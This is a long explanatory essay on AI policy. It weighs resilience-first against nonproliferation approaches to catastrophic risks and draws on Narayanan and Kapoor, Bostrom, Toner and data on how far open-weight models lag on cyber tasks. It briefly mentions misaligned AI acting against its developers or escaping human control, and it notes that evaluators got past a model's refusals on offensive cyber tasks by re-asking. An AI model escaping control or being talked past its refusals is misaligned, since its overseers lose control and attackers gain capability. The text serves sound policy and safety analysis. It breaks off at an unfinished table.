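# Which catastrophic AI risks a resilience-first policy leaves uncovered

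## What does a resilience-first AI policy ask for, and what does it reject?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), resilience is a society's capacity to prepare for, limit, withstand and recover from harm. A government that puts resilience first works mainly on the things an attack or accident would hit, such as software, hospitals and power grids, and on the institutions that would have to respond. It gives much less attention to who may build or use powerful AI. The opposite emphasis is called nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control. Its policies limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Most governments could do some of both, but people disagree about which to rely on more when a dangerous capability appears.

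"AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is probably the best-known case for resilience. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. Much of the essay concerns jobs and the pace of adoption, but Narayanan and Kapoor also want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risks. These risks include waves of AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons, and AI systems that act outside human authority, and a policy that handles one of them well may handle another badly.

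### The normal-technology thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet, which transformed economies while people stayed in charge of them. They mean this as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They contrast this view with the expectation of superintelligence, meaning highly autonomous AI with abilities far beyond those of people. Their main argument is that AI's effects will take time, because inventing a method, building a product on it and reorganising work around the product are separate steps, each with its own speed limits. Factories had electric dynamos for decades before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign the factory layout. The essay's figures for AI show a similar pattern. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that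 use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reduces its thesis to the claim that a long causal chain lies between a gain in AI capability and its effect on society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so governments, firms and individuals have many chances to intervene along that chain. They think this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it and better technical design cannot remove them. They also deny that "normal" means harmless or predictable.

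Narayanan and Kapoor offer all this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. A median forecast is a poor guide to catastrophes, which lie in the tail of the distribution, so their policy argument also rests on uncertainty. They expect people who fear superintelligence and people who doubt it to keep disagreeing. They see no way to settle the matter by calculation, because there is no useful set of similar past events and no precise model of AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They therefore want governments to prefer measures that people with very different values can accept, and that still help, or at least do no damage, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They also argue that a liberal democracy cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom because of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Paying for better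 defences meets that standard far more easily than requiring a licence to build a model.

### Four ways to govern a new technology

The essay's definition of resilience comes from *Resilience*, a 2017 law review article by Marchant and Stevens of Arizona State University. In its simplest form, they write, resilience is "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They give the example of a local electricity network in a storm. If the network is resilient, fewer homes lose power, and those that do get it back quickly.

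Marchant and Stevens treat resilience as one of four tools, which they sort by when each acts and whether it lets a technology go ahead.

| Tool | Acts | Stance | Example where it should lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before harm | Permissive | A new chemical |
| Precaution | Before harm | Prohibitive | Genetic modification of a flu virus |
| Liability | After harm | Prohibitive | A self-driving car accident |
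| Resilience | After harm | Permissive | Artificial intelligence |

Risk analysis estimates a danger from data and then reduces it to an acceptable level, which works for a chemical because laboratories can test it. Precaution holds a technology back until someone has shown it to be safe, so people forgo its benefits while they wait. Liability makes whoever caused an injury pay for it, but it fails when the victim cannot prove the cause or the company has gone bankrupt. Resilience relies on plans that people make in advance and carry out once something has gone wrong, with tools such as monitoring programmes, redundant systems, stockpiles and kill switches.

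Narayanan and Kapoor think risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly because nobody can reliably establish the risks before deployment. Past predictions give them some support. In their 2025 guide, they point out that the harms of AI companions and of chatbots that flatter their users surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised. They also cite the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 description of 2026 got the technology strikingly right and the social effects mostly wrong. But his example also supports the case for precaution, because a regulator worried about one specific dangerous capability mainly needs a forecast of the technology, which Kokotajlo got right.

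Marchant and Stevens also support the essay's position less firmly than it may seem. Their article recommends a mix of all four tools, with the weights depending on the stakes. They assigned AI to resilience because in 2017 they judged the risk from superintelligence to be "diffuse and distant", too remote to justify giving up AI's benefits, a judgement that may no longer hold. They assigned the modified flu virus to precaution because its escape could be catastrophic and irreversible, and they note that the case for acting beforehand is much stronger when the likely risks are of that kind. According to a summary of the article from the ASU College of Law, resilience measures "cannot and should not replace" the two preventive tools entirely. By the article's reasoning, a particular AI risk could also call for precaution if the likely harm were catastrophic and irreversible.

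The April 2025 essay uses "resilience" more broadly than Marchant and Stevens, from whom it borrows the concept. They reserve the word for limiting damage after something fails. Narayanan and Kapoor also apply it to shocks that have not yet hurt anyone, such as the theft of a company's model or the release of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. They want to reduce both the chance that such a shock leads to harm and the severity of any harm that follows. Requiring suppliers to screen orders for dangerous genetic material therefore counts as resilience, even though it works by prevention. So it is a mistake to object that a resilience-first policy means waiting for a disaster and then cleaning up.

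### What the policy asks for

Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups. One protects society in general by strengthening the foundations of democracy, such as the free press and fair labour markets, especially where AI weakens them. Another builds the capacity to make good policy through research on AI risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, more technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI. A third consists of direct defences. Governments would set up early warning systems, develop defences against identified risks, require organisations to report adverse events, protect whistleblowers and independent researchers from retaliation and lawsuits, and give defenders such as software developers a reason to adopt AI.

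The paper calls these three groups "no regret" policies because they help however AI develops. This is the strongest part of the position, because someone who expects superintelligence within a few years and someone who thinks the idea is incoherent can both support hospital cybersecurity.

The remaining measures are open release of models, more competition between developers, wide access to AI for defence, and polycentricity, which means having many regulators instead of one, ideally in some competition with each other. If AI is a normal technology, these measures spread power and remove single points of failure. "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that if it is not, they could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The paper recommends pursuing them cautiously for now and improving governments' readiness to change course. That is reasonable for some of them, since a legislature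 can merge regulators again or revise competition law. It suits open release badly, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. A government that changes course afterwards can only affect later models.

A later essay by the same two authors, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2026, adds practical detail to the programme. They want experts to use AI tools to stage attacks on schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, to find weaknesses before criminals do. They also want bug bounties, which are payments for reporting software flaws, to cover more than technology companies' products. For biology, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar products, tracking of dangerous materials, and having trusted experts try to get past these controls and report the gaps.

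Narayanan and Kapoor also write there that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. This is a slight overstatement, since their own list includes transparency requirements for developers. The larger burden falls on government. Resilience needs legislation, money and coordination between many agencies, and they acknowledge that the US federal government is bad at this. They give this as one reason restrictions, which the executive branch can impose alone, look so attractive.

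### What it rejects

Narayanan and Kapoor define nonproliferation as policies that seek to limit the number of actors who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls on hardware or software, licensing requirements for building or distributing powerful models, and bans on open-weight release. They also use the word for a way of thinking that places control as high up as possible, with governments or model developers rather than users. In this broader sense, a company practises nonproliferation when it removes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses from a model, or stops other firms from retraining it.

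Some of their objections concern enforcement. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so restrictions would require unprecedented international coordination and increasingly harsh surveillance, while criminals would ignore the licences. The other objections concern what would happen if enforcement worked. A few companies would dominate the market, and a flaw in one widely used model would expose every product built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through Windows because almost everyone used it. Fewer researchers would have the deep access to models that safety work requires. Defenders might lose tools that determined attackers could still build. A society that had relied on keeping capable models scarce would have weak defences when one leaked.

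Narayanan and Kapoor reject some interventions more strongly than others. Their 2025 essay allows "limited exceptions", and their 2026 essay describes a spectrum of "extraordinary" interventions. A measure ranks higher on the spectrum if it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses the normal processes of democratic government. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Export controls on chips and voluntary testing of models before release both rank low, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such testing could help if it gave defenders more time. They even grant that limiting access to advanced systems might be useful in the short run, but they oppose a policy that depends on it.

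### Why slow adoption does not protect against misuse

In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's slow adoption leaves time to deal with its effects on jobs, but they don't rely on slow adoption in their view of misuse. They were replying to Derek Thompson, a journalist who accepted their thesis for jobs but rejected it for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They say an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A hospital has to approve a new tool, buy it, connect it to old systems and train its staff, while a criminal can just download it.

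The misuse argument depends instead on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. In software, Narayanan and Kapoor think it usually helps defenders, who can find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers find them. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of unusual input to make it fail. Fuzzers have been better than people at finding flaws for years and anyone can download one, yet they became standard tools of defence. For biological weapons, the argument is that an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that written instructions do not convey, and each of these gives defenders a chance to intervene.

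Evidence that companies are slow to adopt AI therefore does not support the claim that society can absorb its misuse. It may even count against that claim, since most defenders are organisations, and a hospital that takes years to adopt a defensive tool is exposed in the meantime. The authors partly acknowledge this. They recall that early internet worms briefly but completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading commercial websites, and they do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default.

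They propose the same downstream defences against misalignment, where an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user. They argue that secure infrastructure protects against hostile systems as well as hostile people. In this case they also rely on slow adoption, since they expect organisations to withhold important decisions from any system that has not proved reliable on lesser ones. They class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true level may be zero.

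### One phishing attack, step by step

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) set out a more systematic version of the downstream idea a year before the essay appeared. It divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and a wider impact follows. The paper calls measures that act on development or diffusion "capability-modifying" and later measures "adaptation". Adaptation comes in three kinds: avoidance makes the dangerous use less likely, defence stops the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage after that.

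Their running example is a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing emails, messages tailored to particular people, to trick employees of a weapons manufacturer into giving access to its systems. At the development step, the AI company could train the model to refuse such requests. At the diffusion step, it could offer the model only through its own servers, watch for abuse and cut off customers who break the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also use phishing as an example, doubt that refusal training can do much here, because a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a thief.

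Suppose the criminal gets the model anyway. Avoidance now means making the attack harder or riskier to attempt. The weapons maker keeps its staff's names and contact details out of public view, and the state makes punishment a credible threat. Defence begins once the emails arrive. Training and automatic warnings help employees to recognise them, and only a few employees can open the sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval. Remedy applies if the criminal still gets in and sells the designs to a foreign government. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the company could have put false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer cannot trust what it has bought. The home government could also make working for the buyer less attractive to engineers, because plans are often of little use without people who know how to carry them out. Even a remedy can depend on preparation, since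 the false documents have to be in place before the theft.

Bernardi and colleagues share much of the essay's doubt about controlling models at the source. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 had needed. But Bernardi and colleagues draw a milder conclusion from such numbers. They offer adaptation as a complement to limits on capability, as flood barriers complement cuts in carbon emissions. Their recommendations include staged release, in which a company widens access to a new model gradually so that society has time to adapt. Everything in their framework after the diffusion step is compatible with the essay, but unlike the essay, they also keep the first two steps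 in use.

Some people who start from other premises also support resilience as a guiding aim. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026), published in March by the American policy research institution RAND, argues that resilience should be the central goal of public policy on AI because experts disagree so strongly about where the technology is going. It defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. The paper came from RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence, which is named after a prospect that Narayanan and Kapoor play down. A second RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), followed in July. It argues that AI accidents will be a normal part of life, and that even a modest advantage in coping with them could compound into a decisive lead for the country that has it. The March paper contrasts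 resilience with doing nothing about social media and with waiting to see what happens with AI. The Princeton essay argues against a different alternative, and a reader can accept RAND's argument in full and still want limits on who obtains the most dangerous models.

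## What must be true of a harm for resilience to absorb it?

In the United Kingdom, collisions between vehicles and pedestrians rose and then fell. Bernardi and colleagues use this as an example of a society adapting to a technology, and they attribute the fall partly to speed limits and road safety campaigns. The deaths were irreversible, but the country survived them, and officials could count the collisions and change the law to protect other people.

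A resilience-first policy works on harms that resemble road deaths in these respects. Five conditions matter most:

1. Society survives the first instance of the harm.
2. People notice the harm in time to act.
3. A defence exists, and people can deploy it faster than the harm spreads.
4. The defences do not all fail together.
5. The society that has to respond keeps its ability to respond.

These five tests are this reference's own synthesis, drawn from research on technological accidents and human extinction. None of the works discussed below lists all five. Most are matters of degree. A harm that passes all five may still be terrible, but society can limit the damage, recover and do better next time. If a harm fails one, society can rely less on recovery and learning and must do more in advance.

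Simpler rules, such as using resilience for unknown dangers or prevention for catastrophic ones, do little to settle which approach to use. In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Baum (2015) compared resilience with conventional risk analysis for these kinds of threat and found the two comparably suitable.

### The case for learning from error

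The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for resilience. He defended it in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to the magazine *American Scientist* written days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. He objected to the demand that a technology be guaranteed harmless before anyone tries it, a standard the steam engine would have failed. Proving that no harm will occur is also very expensive, because researchers have to rule out one hypothetical danger after another. Early versions of most machines are unreliable, and engineers find the faults by using them, so more faults remain when there are fewer trials.

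Wildavsky also thought that too much prevention makes the remaining accidents worse. If the law requires protection against every conceivable danger, small firms cannot afford to comply and large organisations take over. Accidents become rarer, but an unexpected one can be catastrophic, because everyone responds in the same way and society has already spent on prevention the resources it needs to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly when they warn that restrictions on AI create single points of failure.

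He said that leaving everything to resilience would overload society's capacity to respond, so he wanted governments to guard in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous harms and deal with the rest as they appeared. He thought the right balance depends on how far people trust future generations to choose wisely. But that trust makes sense only if future generations can still choose, and some harms would leave them unable to.

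In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he thought resilience was usually the better strategy. In his view, anticipation works better only when people know what will go wrong, when, how and how badly, and then act on that knowledge. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a magazine article about Wildavsky's ideas, describes how a resilient society learns. Very large numbers of people try small experiments with unknown results, some of them are harmed, and everyone else finds out where the danger is. This argument is convincing for drugs and new machines, but it requires each experiment to be small compared with the society that is supposed to learn from it.

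### Surviving the first instance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by the size of the group in danger and by whether that group could recover. It calls a harm "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it annihilates them or cripples them irreversibly. An existential risk is a risk of a terminal harm to humanity as a whole. People developed their institutions and attitudes to danger by living through disasters that humanity endured, such as smallpox, two world wars, the nuclear accident at Chernobyl and the chemical disaster at Bhopal. After an existential catastrophe, nobody could use the lesson, so Bostrom considered it "unworkable" to wait for one, limit the damage and learn from it. He called instead for foresight and a willingness to accept the moral and economic sacrifices that prevention requires.

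Bostrom's example is the first atomic explosion, which some people at the time feared might ignite the atmosphere. This was later shown to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because decision-makers can act only on the best estimate they have. They could not have settled the question safely by trial and error, because the test itself might have caused the catastrophe. Wildavsky recognised this problem in his 1979 letter, writing that only theory is left where experience is unsafe. He added that the evils people can imagine are endless compared with those that have happened.

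Bostrom's own list shows why that worried him. It includes nuclear war and engineered viruses, but also the possibility that people live in a computer simulation that someone might switch off. An expensive precaution against an unrecoverable harm therefore also needs a plausible account of how the harm would happen and how the precaution would make it less likely.

The test also depends on whose survival is at stake. Bostrom notes that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, although it could destroy the cities it hit. Humanity would learn from such a war, but too late to help the people of those cities. The world could therefore survive some harms that no government should accept as a way to learn.

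The value of learning from a harm depends on surviving it. Suppose, for illustration, that cyberattacks cost a country $1 billion in the first year, and that defenders learn enough to cut the loss by 30% every year. The second year costs $700 million, the third $490 million and the tenth about $40 million. The total stays below $1 billion ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about $3.3 billion, however long the attacks go on. This limit holds even if the country starts with no idea how to defend itself.

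Suppose that an event from which nobody can recover has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of getting through 50 years without it is 0.99^50, or 60.5%. If people halve the yearly chance beforehand, that figure rises to 77.8%. Learning from the event can't raise it further, because nobody would recover to apply the lessons.

The cyberattack example assumes that defenders learn faster than attackers. If attackers improved faster and the yearly loss grew by 10%, total losses would reach about $16 billion after ten years and keep rising. The other example assumes that people can learn about an unrecoverable event only by suffering it, but they can also learn from near misses and smaller failures. If these lessons cut the yearly chance of the event by 5% every year, starting from 1%, the chance of avoiding it for 50 years would be about 83%, which is higher than if the yearly chance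 were halved once at the start. Trial and error can therefore help even against an unrecoverable harm, provided that some survivable event resembles it closely enough.

### Noticing the harm and outrunning it

Surviving a first instance gives people a chance to respond, but they can still fail to take it. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), explain how this happens by dividing the defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from becoming global. They call the last layer "resilience", meaning only humanity's ability to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word much more broadly, to include most of the response layer and part of prevention.

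To cause extinction, a danger has to get through all three layers. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors write the probability of this happening as *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe of this kind kills everyone. With invented values of 10%, 20% and 5%, the result is 0.1%. Halving any of the three numbers halves the result, so they advise spending money where it can achieve the most halvings.

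For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 100% because the damage is global almost as soon as the asteroid lands. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore spend nothing on containing the damage and would instead fund asteroid deflection and secure food supplies. When every layer has a fair chance of working and the budget is large, they would fund all three, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out.

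The response layer can fail because nobody sees the harm. Industry used asbestos widely before people realised that it damaged health. Asbestos didn't threaten civilisation, and there were ways to stop using it, but people kept breathing it in while the danger stayed hidden. A disease with a long incubation period creates the same problem more quickly, since carriers travel and infect others before anyone has symptoms. Detecting a harm helps only if people can still do something about it.

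Resilience can also fail because the harm grows too fast. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors use epidemics as their typical case of a harm that grows by spreading itself, and note that an early response to exponential growth helps far more than a late one. If infections double every three days, a two-week delay means about 25 times as many cases. Slowing the spread also helps if some other measure can eventually stop it.

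Whether a harm moves too fast for resilience to absorb depends on how quickly the defender can respond. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then introduced new circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, use this example to show that governments can regulate a dangerous use of automation when it appears. The response is a good example of resilience, but it came too late for the first crash. Regulators could prepare for the next one because markets had survived the first.

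Sometimes no adequate defence exists yet. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control pest mice and accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unprotected mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The experiment shows that a change in the threat can suddenly weaken a defence that people already have and trust, although it cannot show how an altered human virus would behave.

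### Defences that fail together

A society may have several good defences and still lose them all at once. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if a single event can disable all three, they may fail together closer to one time in ten, and the second and third then add almost no protection.

One disaster can remove the protection against another, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show with the deadliest accident in aviation history, the 1977 collision of two planes on a runway in Tenerife. Airports normally reduce the danger of such collisions by keeping taxiing planes off runways that others are using to take off. But a terrorist attack at another airport had forced airlines to divert their flights, and the resulting congestion meant that planes had to taxi along the runway.

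Their formula allows for this, because *g* and *e* are the chances of failure once the earlier layers have failed. But the formula is easy to misuse. A hospital's backup system may work 99% of the time on ordinary days but much less often during an attack on the network it shares with the main system. Anyone who multiplies the ordinary failure rates together will think the hospital is safer than it is.

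Wildavsky's remedy was for a country to use several sources of energy, so that no single problem could cut off its supply. Solar power was small in scale and needed no central coordination, but it might fall short if the climate changed or demand stayed high for a long time. Nuclear power could cover those cases. He argued against special restrictions on nuclear power, but wrote that he would want to limit it if it came to dominate the industry. So even a strong defender of resilience would accept some limits on a technology to keep defences independent of each other.

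### Keeping the ability to respond

A crisis can also damage the people and institutions that have to deal with it. For example, Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors warn against storing the contingency plans for a power cut on computers. On a larger scale, a regional war may threaten nobody outside the region, but it makes governments less willing to cooperate against the next pandemic.

This loss can be gradual. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is that a single abrupt event destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent AI pursuing a goal that conflicts with human survival. An accumulative risk is that many smaller disruptions weaken society over a long period, until an event it could once have handled causes an irreversible collapse.

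Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have left people unable to agree on basic facts. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, household devices are easy to hack, and governments watch their citizens closely. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people riot, and widespread distrust makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack. A government that judged each earlier problem separately could have correctly concluded that each was survivable.

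Such a collapse might not be permanent, since civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 showed how a local crisis can become a global one. The pandemic supports the claim that harm now spreads further, but it is weak evidence that recovery would be impossible, because it disrupted the whole world without destroying it. The scenario is also a thought experiment with no probability attached. Kasirzadeh allows a weaker version, in which the accumulated damage is catastrophic but not existential, and that version is easier to defend.

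Another objection is that nobody can track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh agrees that they are complex and answers that researchers should therefore look for warning signs and simulate how the disruptions combine. Her paper leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Until someone finds out, a government could know that its capacity to respond is shrinking without knowing how much is left.

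Kasirzadeh would use a different policy for each kind of risk. For decisive risks, she recommends central control similar to nuclear nonproliferation, including international monitoring of advanced AI development. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for danger across the banking system. Narayanan and Kapoor's programme suits accumulative risk well because it includes protecting the free press, supporting fair labour markets and having many regulators. Someone would still need to assess the combined damage, because each regulator sees only its own sector.

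### Which advance measures count as resilience?

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that much of this does not apply to their policy, because they count preparation as resilience. A government that follows them could build detection systems before an outbreak, keep paper copies of its emergency plans and make its backup systems independent. Each of these measures would help a harm pass a test it might otherwise fail. The reply is right, so pointing out that some harms are irreversible is not enough to reject a resilience-first policy.

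The Knight First Amendment Institute essay's definition of resilience includes minimising the likelihood of harm "when shocks do occur", so resilience in this sense mainly affects what happens after a shock such as the theft of a model. Most measures that would make these shocks rarer count as nonproliferation.

Suppose the invented 1% yearly danger consists of a 10% yearly chance of a shock and a 10% chance that a shock causes unrecoverable harm. Better defences might halve the chance that a shock causes this harm, which would raise the chance of getting through 50 years without it from 60.5% to 77.8%. Using restrictions to halve the number of shocks would have the same effect, and doing both would raise the chance to 88.2%. The arithmetic therefore gives no reason to prefer either defences or restrictions.

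Narayanan and Kapoor favour defences because they expect restrictions to make the remaining shocks more harmful. If a restriction halved the number of shocks but doubled the chance that each one led to disaster, the yearly danger would still be 1%, despite the burden the restriction placed on society. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge they have not considered how the layers affect each other, so their formula cannot show whether this happens. However, they think restricting access to dangerous information may prevent many risks from malicious groups, whatever those groups intend to attack.

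The essay's objection also covers less obvious measures, such as giving a chatbot access to a user's web search history so that it can judge whether a suspicious request is malicious. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as nonproliferation because it moves safety decisions from users to a system that follows the developer's central policy. They argue that such measures give AI systems more autonomy and access to resources, and so increase the danger they are meant to reduce. That is a serious drawback of sharing search history, but it is much less clear that it applies to delaying the publication of a model's weights, which gives the system no new powers.

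How much society loses by ruling out restrictions therefore depends on the harm. If defenders can keep reducing the damage from each shock, as in the cyberattack example, society may lose very little. If they have no adequate defence and could not recover from a single failure, reducing the number of shocks may be the only thing that helps.

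## How much time does society get to prepare, and is it using it?

A defence has to be ready before attackers obtain the capability it guards against. In an April 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available to prepare an "adaptation buffer". It runs from when a capability first appears in a leading model to when it becomes widely available. During that time, people can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it.

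Toner basically agrees with the premises of a familiar case for nonproliferation. AI is getting better at coding and scientific research, which could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon. Some people would try, nobody can reliably stop them at present, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. But because of how the costs of AI change over time, she rejects the usual conclusion that governments must keep models with these capabilities from spreading indefinitely.

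### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

The cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, but once someone has reached a certain level of performance, the cost of matching it falls fast. Toner therefore separates two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers whichever models are the most capable at the time, while a fixed-capability target covers every model that has reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage.

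Governments can keep up with a target that moves with the frontier for as long as the best models need computing clusters that few organisations can afford. Chip export controls could reduce the number of players able to build a cluster of several hundred thousand chips, but they could not stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. Misuse usually calls for a target set at a fixed capability level, because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one.

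Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which building a small nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by monitoring large stocks and enrichment plants, but would end up watching anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Restrictions would become more invasive and less effective every year. They could still delay the spread of a given capability, so Toner supports limited delays. Her argument covers only misuse, and she is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control.

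### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains the falling cost with a simple model. A developer spends *i* on computing, which buys *b* = *h*(*i*) operations, where *h* depends on the price and speed of chips. Those operations produce an AI system with performance *p* = *a*(*b*), where *a* depends on the quality of the algorithms, so *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)).

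As chips and algorithms improve, reaching a given level of AI performance costs less, so more people can do it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given amount of money also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. They adapted both ideas from Tucker and colleagues' *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of data a model needs.

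Their clearest example is image recognition. Training a model to classify pictures from ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Two trends explain most of the fall. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed about every nine months. Over four years, better chips would make the task 4 times cheaper and better algorithms about 40 times cheaper. Together they would make it about 160 times cheaper, reducing $1,000 to about $6.

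If a dangerous capability became cheaper at the same rate as image recognition, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $28 million after one year, $8 million after two and $600,000 after four. Image recognition may not be typical, though, and Pilz and colleagues note that there is less analysis of other fields.

The performance effect makes a buffer possible. The companies that spend the most keep getting better models for their money, so they usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and can warn everyone else. They could also use their stronger models to build defences against weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues think this could work for software but warn that biotechnology may favour the attacker so heavily that even a better model would not be enough for defence.

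Open-weight models now match the leading models of about four months earlier. The likely reason this buffer has become so short is that several well-funded developers train models almost as good as the leaders' and then publish the weights, so nobody else has to pay for the training. Falling training costs do not explain it, because at the rate for image recognition, training gets only about a third cheaper in four months. While training stays expensive, the length of the buffer depends heavily on what a few developers decide to publish.

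### How long the buffer lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines many tests of ability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. The true gap may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight.

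For cyberattacks, the best evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months between open-weight and closed models.

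The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results are better evidence of how the models compare with each other than of how they would do against a well-protected company. Attempts were also cheap. One run of the network attack cost about $85 with the closed models and $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, got less far but cost only $1.19. It refused a few of the short tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

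Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a lag of 5.7 months, based on work by Lyptus Research. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, in October 2026. The groups used different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap has widened again. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, gave no lag in months but judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

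Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate for cyberattacks, but AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities, so the figure may not hold for biology. Toner thought in April 2025 that one buffer had already begun there. OpenAI had just said that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. If open-weight models trail in biology by about as much as they do on general tests, that buffer had run out by mid-2026.

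Theft of a model's weights could end a buffer at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment published in February with guidance from over 100 experts, found no confirmed public case of such theft by December 2025. It also warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

### How long defences take

The most common defence in software is a patch, an update that repairs a flaw. In 2025, organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, up from 32 days the year before, according to SecurityWeek's coverage of a Verizon report on data breaches. They patched only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%, so the median presumably leaves out the ones they never fixed. The median organisation also had more of these flaws to patch, 16 compared with 11 in 2024, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

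Larger defences take longer, as the table shows. The vaccine figure runs from the publication of the COVID-19 virus's genome in January 2020 to Britain's authorisation of a vaccine that December. The figure for the EU's AI Act runs from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to the law's entry into force in August 2024.

| Defence | Time needed | Compared with a buffer of four to seven months |
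|---|---|---|
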